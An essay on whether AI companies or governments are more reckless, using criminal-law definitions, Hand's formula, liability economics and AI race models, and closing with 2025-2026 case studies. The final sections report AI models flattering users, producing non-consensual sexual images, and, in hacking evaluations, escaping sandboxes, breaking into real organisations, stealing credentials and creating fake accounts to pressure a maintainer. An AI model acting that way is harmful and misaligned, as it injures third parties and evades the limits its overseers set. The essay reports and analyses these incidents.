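# Are companies or governments more reckless with AI, and what follows for safety policy?

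## What would make one actor more reckless than another?

Private companies build almost all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments regulate those companies, buy from them, and run their own AI in welfare offices, police forces and armies. People who worry about AI disagree over whether to fear companies or governments more. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that market incentives co-opted two AI companies founded out of distrust of corporate AI. Others see the state as the greater danger. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic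 and the Pentagon* (2026), much of the press coverage portrayed the Pentagon as reckless and the company as principled. Inglesant (2025), in *Responsible AI*, blames both governments and large corporations.

Americans tend to distrust both the government and companies on AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Between 2024 and 2026, distrust of the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The White House changed hands in between, so many respondents were probably judging the people in office, and such figures should be read with that in mind.

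### What recklessness means

Criminal law defines "reckless" more precisely than these arguments do. Under section 2.02(2)(c) of the *Model Penal Code*, a template that American legal scholars drafted for US states to copy, someone who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" acts recklessly if doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. In other words, recklessness is knowingly taking a substantial risk of harm to others that the expected benefit does not justify. Australia's federal criminal code took its concept of recklessness from the American code, according to the Australian Attorney-General's Department.

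Whether taking a risk is reckless depends on the reason for taking it as well as its size. The Code's drafters gave the example of a surgeon who performs an operation that will very likely kill the patient, but who reasonably believes the patient has no safer option. The surgeon knowingly takes a large risk but is not reckless, because the purpose justifies it.

Negligence differs from recklessness in what the actor knows. A negligent person should have seen the risk but did not. Malice, in the everyday sense of wanting to hurt someone, falls under what the Code calls acting "purposely". Hawaii's penal code dropped the word "malice" for good reason. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* criticizes earlier statutes for defining it so vaguely that it covered every degree of fault. Capacity to do harm is also separate from recklessness. An air force can kill more people than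 a chatbot company, but it is reckless only when it takes risks it cannot justify.

Recklessness is a test about states of mind, so applying it to organisations takes care. The Code counts corporations as "persons" where relevant but does not mention government agencies in that definition, so calling a ministry reckless is a moral judgement that borrows a legal standard. Knowledge is also scattered within a large organisation, and a tester may know of a flaw that the chief executive has never heard of. Leaders may know that a product is dangerous but never ask what specifically could go wrong. Ferzan (2001) argues in *Opaque Recklessness* that the Code's definition, as it stands, does not cover this state of mind. Massachusetts jury instructions set a looser standard, under which a defendant is reckless if they consciously chose a course of action and "should have known of the serious danger".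 The looser standard seems better for judging organisations, since the stricter one rewards a company or agency for not running safety tests.

### Weighing a release

To decide whether a risk is justified, American lawyers often start from an accident in New York harbour. In January 1944 a barge called the Anna C broke from her moorings, struck a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. Her attendant had gone ashore the day before, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that a barge breaks loose (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who skips a precaution is at fault when

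B < P × L,

that is, when the precaution costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Hand's court held that the owner should have kept someone aboard during the working hours of daylight.

The same calculation applies to releasing a model. Suppose a developer, the organisation that trains a model, is about to launch a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. (All the figures here are invented.) Testers find that users can get the model to help attack hospital computer networks. Another month of work on safeguards would cost the firm $40 million in wages and delayed revenue. The testers estimate that the chance of a serious attack is 10 in 1,000 without the safeguards and 4 in 1,000 with them, and that an attack would cause $10 billion in damage. The safeguards would therefore reduce expected harm from $100 million to $40 million.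 This $60 million reduction is greater than the $40 million cost of the work, so Hand's test requires the firm to do it.

The burden of a precaution can also fall on other people. Perry (2024) imagines a driver who could slow a bus at a cost of $50 to spare pedestrians $500 of expected injury. If the passengers are medical staff on their way to a hospital, and their late arrival costs patients $480, the total cost of slowing down is $530 and the precaution is no longer worth taking. Similarly, if a month without the model costs the imaginary developer's customers $30 million, the burden rises to $70 million and the delay fails the test. A cheaper precaution, such as launching on time but only to vetted customers, might still pass.

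If the damage estimate is doubled to $20 billion, the delay prevents $120 million of expected harm and is warranted again. Nobody can estimate the odds of an unprecedented attack precisely enough to settle such a close case, and two honest people could disagree about whether to delay. That is one reason to call a decision reckless only when the expected harm far exceeds the cost of preventing it and the people in charge knew this. Launching without the month's work would be reckless, even if no attack ever came, if the executives believed that an attack would cause $200 billion in damage. The work would then prevent $1.2 billion of expected harm, about 17 times its full cost.

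A benefits office that uses software to flag fraud faces the same trade-off between the cost of precautions and the harm they could prevent. The cost is the pay of caseworkers who check each flag, and the harm is families losing income over false accusations. The trade-off is harder to assess for an army or an intelligence service, because the benefit it seeks is security, which has no market price, and officials may classify the evidence of that benefit.

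### Who deploys, and in what role

Deployment means putting an AI system to use, whether publicly or privately. A developer can offer a model over the internet, which lets the developer watch for misuse and withdraw access. It can publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, but it can't recall them once people have downloaded them. It can also use the model internally, where outsiders may not know the model exists. A government agency or armed force deploys a system when it uses that system in its own operations, regardless of who built it.

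Industry contains at least two kinds of decision-maker. Developers decide what to build and release, and business customers decide how to use it. A bank that lets a purchased model refuse loans without checking its decisions has made its own choice, whatever the developer told it. One organisation often does both. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports, and found that the same organisation had developed and deployed the system in almost 45% of them.

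Governments have more roles in AI than companies do. As users, they apply it to people who often cannot opt out, for example at a border or during a police stop. As buyers, they shape what suppliers build, and *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* fairly points out that a defence department routinely buys lethal products and can reasonably ask for things that no ordinary customer would. As regulators, they can be reckless by failing to act on a known danger. A government that owned AI development would make the developer's decisions itself. Governments are also rivals of other states, which gives them a motive to be less careful in all these roles. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Cost of Conscience* describes strong temptations to bypass AI regulation for strategic advantage.

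These roles conflicted in the Anthropic dispute, where the Pentagon was a customer. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake by threatening Anthropic* quotes a Pentagon spokesman's argument that no company should dictate the terms of operational decisions. The argument has force, since voters can remove a government but not a supplier. But the Pentagon, unlike any private customer, could also label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and it threatened to do so. That label could have forced other contractors to drop Anthropic's models.

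Governments also differ from one another, as do companies. A democracy has courts, elections and a free press that can expose a bad system, while an autocracy has weaker versions of these or none. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes both governments as tightening their oversight of AI developers, but similar oversight under different constraints can lead to very different conduct. Among companies, Anthropic presents itself as the most ethically minded AI developer, a claim that needs to be checked against its conduct, as any company's would. Most of the recent evidence comes from American companies and agencies, and a finding about US police departments may not hold for Chinese or Danish ones.

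### Three readings of "more reckless"

Calling one side more reckless can mean that it shows worse judgement per decision, that it has done more harm in total so far, or that it runs the greater risk of catastrophe. The side that is more reckless in one sense may not be in another, as three invented actors show.

| Actor | Deployments | Unjustified deployments | Harm so far | Yearly chance of catastrophe |
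|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | $200 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Welfare agency | 20 | 5 (25%) | $100 million | close to nil |
| Armed force | 10 | 1 (10%) | none | 1 in 1,000 |

The welfare agency has the worst judgement, the developer has done the most harm, and the armed force is the most likely to cause a disaster, although it has hurt nobody. With different numbers, the developer could be the worst on all three measures.

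Judging each decision separately comes closest to the legal definition of recklessness. An investigator needs to know what the people in charge knew beforehand, how burdensome a precaution would have been and what they expected to gain. This information is in test results, internal memos and procurement files. The investigator also needs to examine decisions that ended well, because the outcome of a launch doesn't reliably show whether the decision was reckless.

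Measuring total harm requires counting victims, assessing severity and dividing blame between developer and deployer. It also requires a baseline, since a driverless car that injures people may be replacing a human driver who would have injured more. A large total on its own is weak evidence of anyone's state of mind, because it may reflect wide use.

Evidence about catastrophic risk has to come from tests of what AI systems can do, near misses, the quality of safeguards and expert judgement, because by the time there are catastrophes to count, it is too late. This evidence is easier to dispute than a casualty list. An actor's capacity for lasting harm matters a lot in assessing catastrophic risk, even if its everyday decisions are sound.

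### Why incident counts mislead

Counting reported incidents on each side doesn't show whether companies or governments are more reckless. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count mixes the likelihood that someone reports an incident, the amount of use, and the harm per use. For example, US crash reports involving automated driving systems rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But they estimate that the distance driven more than tripled, from about 57 million miles to 187 million, so the rate fell from about 9.4 incidents per million miles to 5.4.

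Crash reports are unusually good data because a federal order requires companies to file them. For most harms, the databases record only a small fraction of cases. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million US conversations in 2025. That estimate relies heavily on OpenAI's figures for its own product and could be well off, but the AI Incident Database held only 12 matching entries for that year.

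Differences in openness also distort the comparison. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, warns that its counts "track who publishes", so vendors with mature disclosure programmes become more visible. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says of company disclosures that firms that invest more in detection find more violations. A careful firm can therefore look worse than a careless one. Even so, companies disclose little. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents to companies' filings with the US securities regulator and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. Developers also keep internal incident records, which outsiders cannot analyse (*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025).

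Governments can hide more than companies can. Mengesha and colleagues list terrorism-related incidents among those kept secret for national security reasons, and the reporting laws they survey do little to make such incidents public. California's law and, from 2027, New York's cover only a handful of frontier developers. The European Union's law covers anyone who provides or deploys a "high-risk" system, but it does not require authorities to publish the reports.

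Differences in secrecy and scale can together make the less reckless actor look more reckless. Suppose that each unjustified deployment in the table above caused one incident, and that journalists uncovered 16 of the developer's 20 incidents and one of the welfare agency's five. The developer would have 16 publicly known incidents to the agency's one, even though its rate of bad decisions is less than a tenth of the agency's.

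In real databases, too, the apparent main culprit depends on which incidents are counted. Richards and colleagues found large technology companies in 35% of all the incidents they studied. Among incidents where the developer and deployer were both known and were different, however, 37% involved a government institution harming the public, and a third of those concerned police. They caution that a small team of the database's editors submitted many of the police reports, so that share may reflect what a few people chose to look for. Court records, audits and official inquiries are better evidence of judgement, because they can show what executives or officials knew before they acted.

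## Why might a company or a government take too much risk?

Courts use Learned Hand's test to decide whether a skipped precaution was worth taking. Economists use the same reasoning to decide how much care is worth taking overall. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives the example of an accident that would cost 100 and has a 15% chance of happening without precautions. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance to 10%, while high care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%. Adding the cost of care to the expected loss gives 15 for no care, 13 for moderate care and 14 for high care. Moderate care is therefore best, even though high care would prevent more accidents.

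That sum counts everyone's costs, but a company or an official often bears only some of them. Suppose that a decision-maker spends x on care, that an accident then has probability p(x) and would do harm H, and that the decision-maker bears a share s of the harm. Someone who looks only at their own costs will choose x to minimise

x + s·p(x)·H.

The share s covers every way in which harm to others comes back to the decision-maker, including damages, lost customers and lost votes. Suppose the harm H from an accident is $10,000 million and the chance of an accident is p(x) = 0.1·e^(−x/10), where x is spending on care in millions of dollars. With no care the chance is 10%, and each further $6.9 million of care halves it. The decision-maker stops spending when the last dollar of care reduces their expected loss by only a dollar, at x = 10·ln(100s).

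| Share of harm borne (s) | Spending on care ($m) | Chance of accident | Expected harm ($m) | Total cost to everyone ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 0.1% | 10 | 56 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 1% | 100 | 123 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A decision-maker who bears a tenth of the harm spends half as much on care as one who bears all of it, which makes the accident ten times as likely. This saves the decision-maker $23 million and adds $90 million to the expected harm. One more dollar spent on care would then prevent $10 of expected harm, $9 of it to other people. Someone who knows this and still spends no more is at least close to reckless.

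A low share also leads people to start projects they should have dropped. Suppose a product is worth $50 million, all of it to the firm. At s = 0.1, the firm expects to pay $33 million for care and its share of the harm, so it launches the product. But even with ideal care, the total cost to everyone would be $56 million, which is more than the product is worth.

### Why companies bear too little of the harm

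An externality is a cost that falls on people other than the one whose decision causes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. The victims bear costs that the product's price doesn't include. The report also says that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread across many people, delayed or hard to trace.

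Limited liability lowers s further. Shareholders can lose what they invested in a company, but the company's victims can't go after the shareholders' other property. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes what happens when a firm can't pay for all the damage it might do. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 judgment as if it were $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The company can lose at most $100 million, so it may spend too little on running the plant safely.

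In the worked example, a firm with $1 billion in assets that could cause $10 billion of harm has s = 0.1. If the potential harm doubles, the firm still can't lose more than $1 billion, so it keeps spending $23 million on care, although the best amount has risen to $53 million. The law professor Gabriel Weil makes the same point in Noema about an AI system that kills a million people. A developer that would already be bankrupted by the damages has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm could get. The problem begins at much smaller harms for a start-up than for Google, which could pay for a $10 billion accident.

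The legal rule also matters. Under strict liability a firm pays for any accident it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence, because a firm that takes proper care escapes liability. In the example, a firm with more than about $3.7 billion would find it cheaper to spend the full $46 million on care than to risk a lawsuit. Under strict liability it would take that much care only if it had the whole $10 billion. The negligence rule works only if a court can determine what proper care would have been, which is hard for a technology that changes every few months.

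Insurers could in principle make firms more careful by charging careless ones more. But firms that can't pay for the harm they might do have little reason to buy cover. For Shavell's person with $30,000, seven-tenths of the premium on a full policy would pay for losses they would never have borne themselves. A government can make insurance compulsory. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that this tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't. Checking whether a developer has tested a model well enough is much harder than checking whether a factory has sprinklers.

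Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reported in July that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI from their policies. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries mainly that this retreat will slow the use of AI. The retreat also removes a possible check on developers. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reported that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders in October that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than insurers are able to cover.

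Lawsuits do sometimes cost AI companies a lot. The same filing disclosed a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover. But copyright holders know what they own and can organise, whereas a hospital hit by a cyberattack may never learn which model helped the attacker. A company with a bad reputation can also lose customers without being sued, but customers mostly reward safety that protects themselves. A bank that uses a model to answer customers' emails loses nothing when the same model helps someone attack a hospital. Lost business also can't cost a company more than the company is worth, and the same limit applies to liability.

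Two legal proposals try to get around that limit. Weil would have courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that nearly became catastrophes. In a piece for LawAI, he concedes that this fails for dangers that give no warning. A proposal in Lawfare would make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them can't pay for, which would give them a reason to watch one another.

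### Why officials bear too little of it

A large government can tax and borrow, so it could pay for a $10 billion accident. But the official who takes the risk doesn't pay, and often the government doesn't have to either. Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a state without its consent. The United States gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people claim damages for the negligence of federal employees. The Act preserves immunity for officials' discretionary policy choices, for combat in wartime and for injuries abroad. It also rules out punitive damages, so Weil's remedy would not work against a federal agency.

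Exceptions to government liability can cover very large harms. In 1947 fertiliser from a federal export programme exploded aboard a ship at Texas City, killing more than 500 people. In *Dalehite v. United States* (1953) the Supreme Court held that the government was not liable because the decisions behind the programme were discretionary. Congress chose to compensate the victims two years later, though the law did not require it.

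Officials can also conceal harm. When anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed dozens of people, the authorities blamed bad meat, and a Russian president admitted the cause only in 1992. Democracies classify information too, which can keep voters from learning about a failure and punishing those responsible.

Even when harm comes to light, the responsible official may already have left, or the victims may have no vote, as with foreigners, children and future generations. Suppose that half the harm from a risky AI programme would fall on voters, and that a fifth of that half would emerge before the next election. An official who cares only about re-election then has s = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, the same as the firm with $1 billion in assets. The official and the firm have a low s for different reasons, and the model doesn't imply that either reason is generally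 worse.

Unlike the firm, the official is spending other people's money, and so can also be too cautious. A regulator that approves a harmful product faces a scandal, but if it blocks a useful one, the people who would have benefited may never know. For such a regulator, s can exceed 1. At s = 2, it would demand $53 million of care, $7 million more than is worth spending. A government can therefore be too cautious about companies' AI while still being careless with its own military's AI.

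Elections raise s, the share of the harm that officials bear, only when voters notice the harm and blame the people in office, and even then voters also weigh the economy and every other issue. Courts can order an agency to stop an unlawful programme even where they can't award damages. Both checks depend heavily on the press. A family that wrongly loses its benefits can show a reporter the letter, but someone under covert surveillance doesn't know there is anything to report. Officials in an autocracy will usually bear a smaller share because all these checks are weaker there.

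### A race between teams

This section has so far treated each decision-maker as acting alone. Competition gives them another reason to take risks, because a less careful rival may get there first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model of this race that later work most often starts from.

The model is a race between n teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level q between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability q, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at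 e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same q. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth q·e, so the expected gain is ε·q·e/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster, at an expected cost of ε/n. Cutting corners stops paying when the gain equals the cost, which gives

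q = µ/(e·n),

or complete safety if that figure is above 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risk and strong teams can be more careful. If every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, and it chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, e. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader ahead by 0.3 therefore accepts a 70% chance of disaster. The next table applies the three formulas with µ = 2, which means the largest possible difference in capability counts twice as much as abandoning all precautions.

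| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if teams know nothing | If each knows its own capability | If all know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Throughout this table, risk is higher when teams know more, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. But when skill and enmity both matter little, public information can be safer than private. And if teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot, adding teams lowers the risk, because a weak team that takes risks is then less likely to win.

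Several firms compete at the frontier, but a firm that loses can still sell something, so its enmity is moderate. Fewer states compete, but each may fear that a rival will dominate it, so their enmity may be higher. In the table, with everything known, five firms at an enmity of 0.5 run a 45% risk, and two states at an enmity of 1 run a 42% risk. The inputs are invented, so the figures don't estimate real-world risk, but they show that in the model a race between two governments can be nearly as risky as one among several companies.

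### How far the racing goes

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, described a race to the bottom in which firms cut safety until winning is barely worth it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether it had raced or not, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals, such as the United States and China, and likewise finds that the risk of shared ruin does not deter them, though private liability or an agreement to share the prize can.

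*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) connects the race to the care model. If a catastrophe would wipe out all N labs, each lab counts only its own losses, roughly 1/N of the total, when it decides how fast to go, and each also wants the prize for coming first. In Gan's scenario, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period of AI progress in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and it is an assumption, not an estimate.

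Gan attributes about 65% of the gap in risk to the contest for the prize and the rest to the harm labs do to one another. If the starting risk is 25%, the contest's share falls to 44%. In either case, making each lab pay for the harm it does to the others would leave much of the racing in place.

For states, the atomic bomb is the usual precedent. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, recount that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and urged the US government to delay. Colleagues showed this was improbable, but some worry remained until the first test. The government pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk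 of losing control of AI.

### Later replies to the race model

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, and call a race "decisive" if a small lead makes victory very likely. Decisive races are usually more dangerous because skipping precautions improves a team's chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also affects whether openness makes a race safer. In a very decisive race, rivals who learn that they are close sharply reduce their precautions. In a less decisive race, openness mainly leads rivals who learn that they are far apart to take more precautions, so public information is safer than private information.

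The missile race of the 1950s is an example of the harm that secrecy can do. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States believed it was behind and built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team also chooses only once, so no team can respond to a rival's restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that can watch each other and stop. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop provided the other does. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind took much the same position in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, he answered, "I think so." In the model, if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past a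 definite point. Both may race until disaster strikes if they learn of a stop too slowly, or if each doubts that the other would ever stop.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can pause and start again. They race when the danger is low. When it is high, the leader waits for safety research to catch up, and at intermediate levels either outcome is possible. Secret progress makes restraint harder to sustain, since a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Openness therefore helps in this model, though it usually hurts in the 2013 model. There, teams choose only once, so they can use knowledge of a rival's strength only to decide how hard to push. When teams choose repeatedly, openness also lets each team hold back in response to the other's restraint. AI companies make such choices repeatedly, so the later models seem closer to their situation.

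Other critics doubt that there is a race to win. An article in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line and that rivals quickly copy new knowledge, so a lead brings little advantage. If so, enmity should be lower than racing states assume, although officials who believe in a finish line will still race. Competition can even slow firms down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a firm may hold back a product to learn from a rival's mistakes.

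In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers in a two-player race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. A game is very different from decisions in a boardroom or a defence ministry, but the result fits the prediction that weak teams take more risks. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe qualify that prediction for states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

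The type of government also matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that a disaster harms a democracy's leaders more than an autocracy's, and find that races between autocracies are the most dangerous. But a democracy takes less care when racing against an autocracy than against another democracy, so it loses some of the safety advantage that its elections and courts provide.

A government can restrain racing companies by imposing the same limit on all of them. The United States has not done so. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, and Gan's model implies that it will not slow the race. No government has authority over both the United States and China, so any restraint between them would depend on what each could see the other doing.

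## How careful have AI companies been with what they release?

A company that would bear only part of any harm it caused has a reason to skip worthwhile precautions. To find out whether AI companies have skipped them, we have to look at what the people behind particular decisions knew, what a precaution would have cost and who suffered. At least some of this is public for a handful of cases from 2025 and 2026, all involving American companies. Outsiders know much less about how Chinese developers make such decisions.

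### The flattering version of ChatGPT

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI admitted a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations and got lines celebrating hunger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

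Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the update. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

This looks more like negligence than recklessness, because vague unease among a few testers doesn't amount to knowledge of a substantial risk. OpenAI could easily have taken the precaution, though, since nobody urgently needed a new personality for ChatGPT. Its response was quick and fairly candid. Willison (2025), a software developer who had found the company's first statement "relatively thin", was delighted with the fuller one. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI also concluded that it should test for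 behaviour problems as it would for any other safety risk, so it could no longer say that it hadn't thought of sycophancy as dangerous.

### Lawsuits over suicides

More seriously, bereaved families accuse chatbot companies of contributing to deaths. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had died that April at 16, sued OpenAI in California. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his family and offered to help write a suicide note. It also alleges that OpenAI compressed GPT-4o's safety testing into a week to launch before Google, and that the company's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. OpenAI denies causing the death. It says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards.

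All of that is one side's claim and the other side's reply. A court ruling that lets a case proceed doesn't establish the facts either. In a Florida case over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer, a federal judge decided in May 2025 that most of his mother's claims against Character.AI, which makes role-playing chatbots, could go ahead. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury had decided what happened.

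OpenAI's own statements are better evidence of what it knew. On the day the Raines sued, it acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That October it estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Many of them would have been suicidal without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. But from then on OpenAI's leaders knew about the weakness and the number of people exposed to it. Doing nothing would have been reckless, but OpenAI added parental controls and said that a revised model gave far fewer bad answers.

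If the allegation is true, whether OpenAI was reckless in the months before Adam's death depends a lot on those flagged messages. A company that builds software to detect suicidal messages must expect to receive some, and has to decide what happens when the software finds one. Choosing not to act on the flags would be reckless even if no human read them and nobody at OpenAI had ever heard of Adam.

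### Grok's sexualised images

Elon Musk's company xAI had a plainer warning that its tools could produce sexual images of real people. In August 2025 it launched an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting, and a reporter for The Verge found that it made topless videos of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. In late December the social network X, which xAI owned, made it easy to alter other people's photographs with xAI's chatbot Grok. Users told it to undress women and, in some cases, children.

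The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group has fought Musk in court, and estimates scaled up from a sample can be quite inaccurate. Even a tenth of its figure would mean a very large number of people sexualised without their consent.

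On January 9, 2026, xAI limited image generation on X to paying customers. Several days later it said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Regulators in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations. These don't establish that xAI broke the law, but we can judge its conduct morally without a legal finding. This case fits the definition of recklessness better than the others do. xAI had known for months what its image tools would do. It could have blocked such edits from the start, since it announced a block within about three weeks, and it stood to lose only some traffic.

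### Models that hacked real companies

Developers test a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which it must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic responded by checking 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

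Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the tests. Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name, taking login details and gaining access to several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the main public library of Python code. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. Mythos 5 stole that company's credentials and used them to get further in. An experimental model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

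Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble, and it told the victims within four days. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed the break-ins. In September Anthropic withdrew its July claim that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. It had said the models were arguably reasonable to think that everything they met was simulated. Closer study showed that they tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and Mythos 5 usually kept attacking even when researchers replayed the run with clearer evidence. The company also disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, which its first search had missed.

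Anthropic did not know that the test machines were online, so under the Model Penal Code's strict definition it was not reckless about these attacks. But it knew how well its models could hack, and it ran them with their usual safeguards off. It did not check every route to the internet beforehand, and nobody watched the tests as they ran. Either precaution would have been a small burden compared with the damage a capable hacker can do. By the looser Massachusetts standard, which is based on what someone should have known, Anthropic was arguably reckless. OpenAI had at least tried to seal its test environment, although its models did something more alarming to get out.

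To Anthropic's credit, the break-ins are publicly known because the company searched its records for them. A developer that never searched would have a better reputation today.

### The British test

While Anthropic was investigating, a similar incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests frontier models, often before release. In late July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full capabilities. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

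In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

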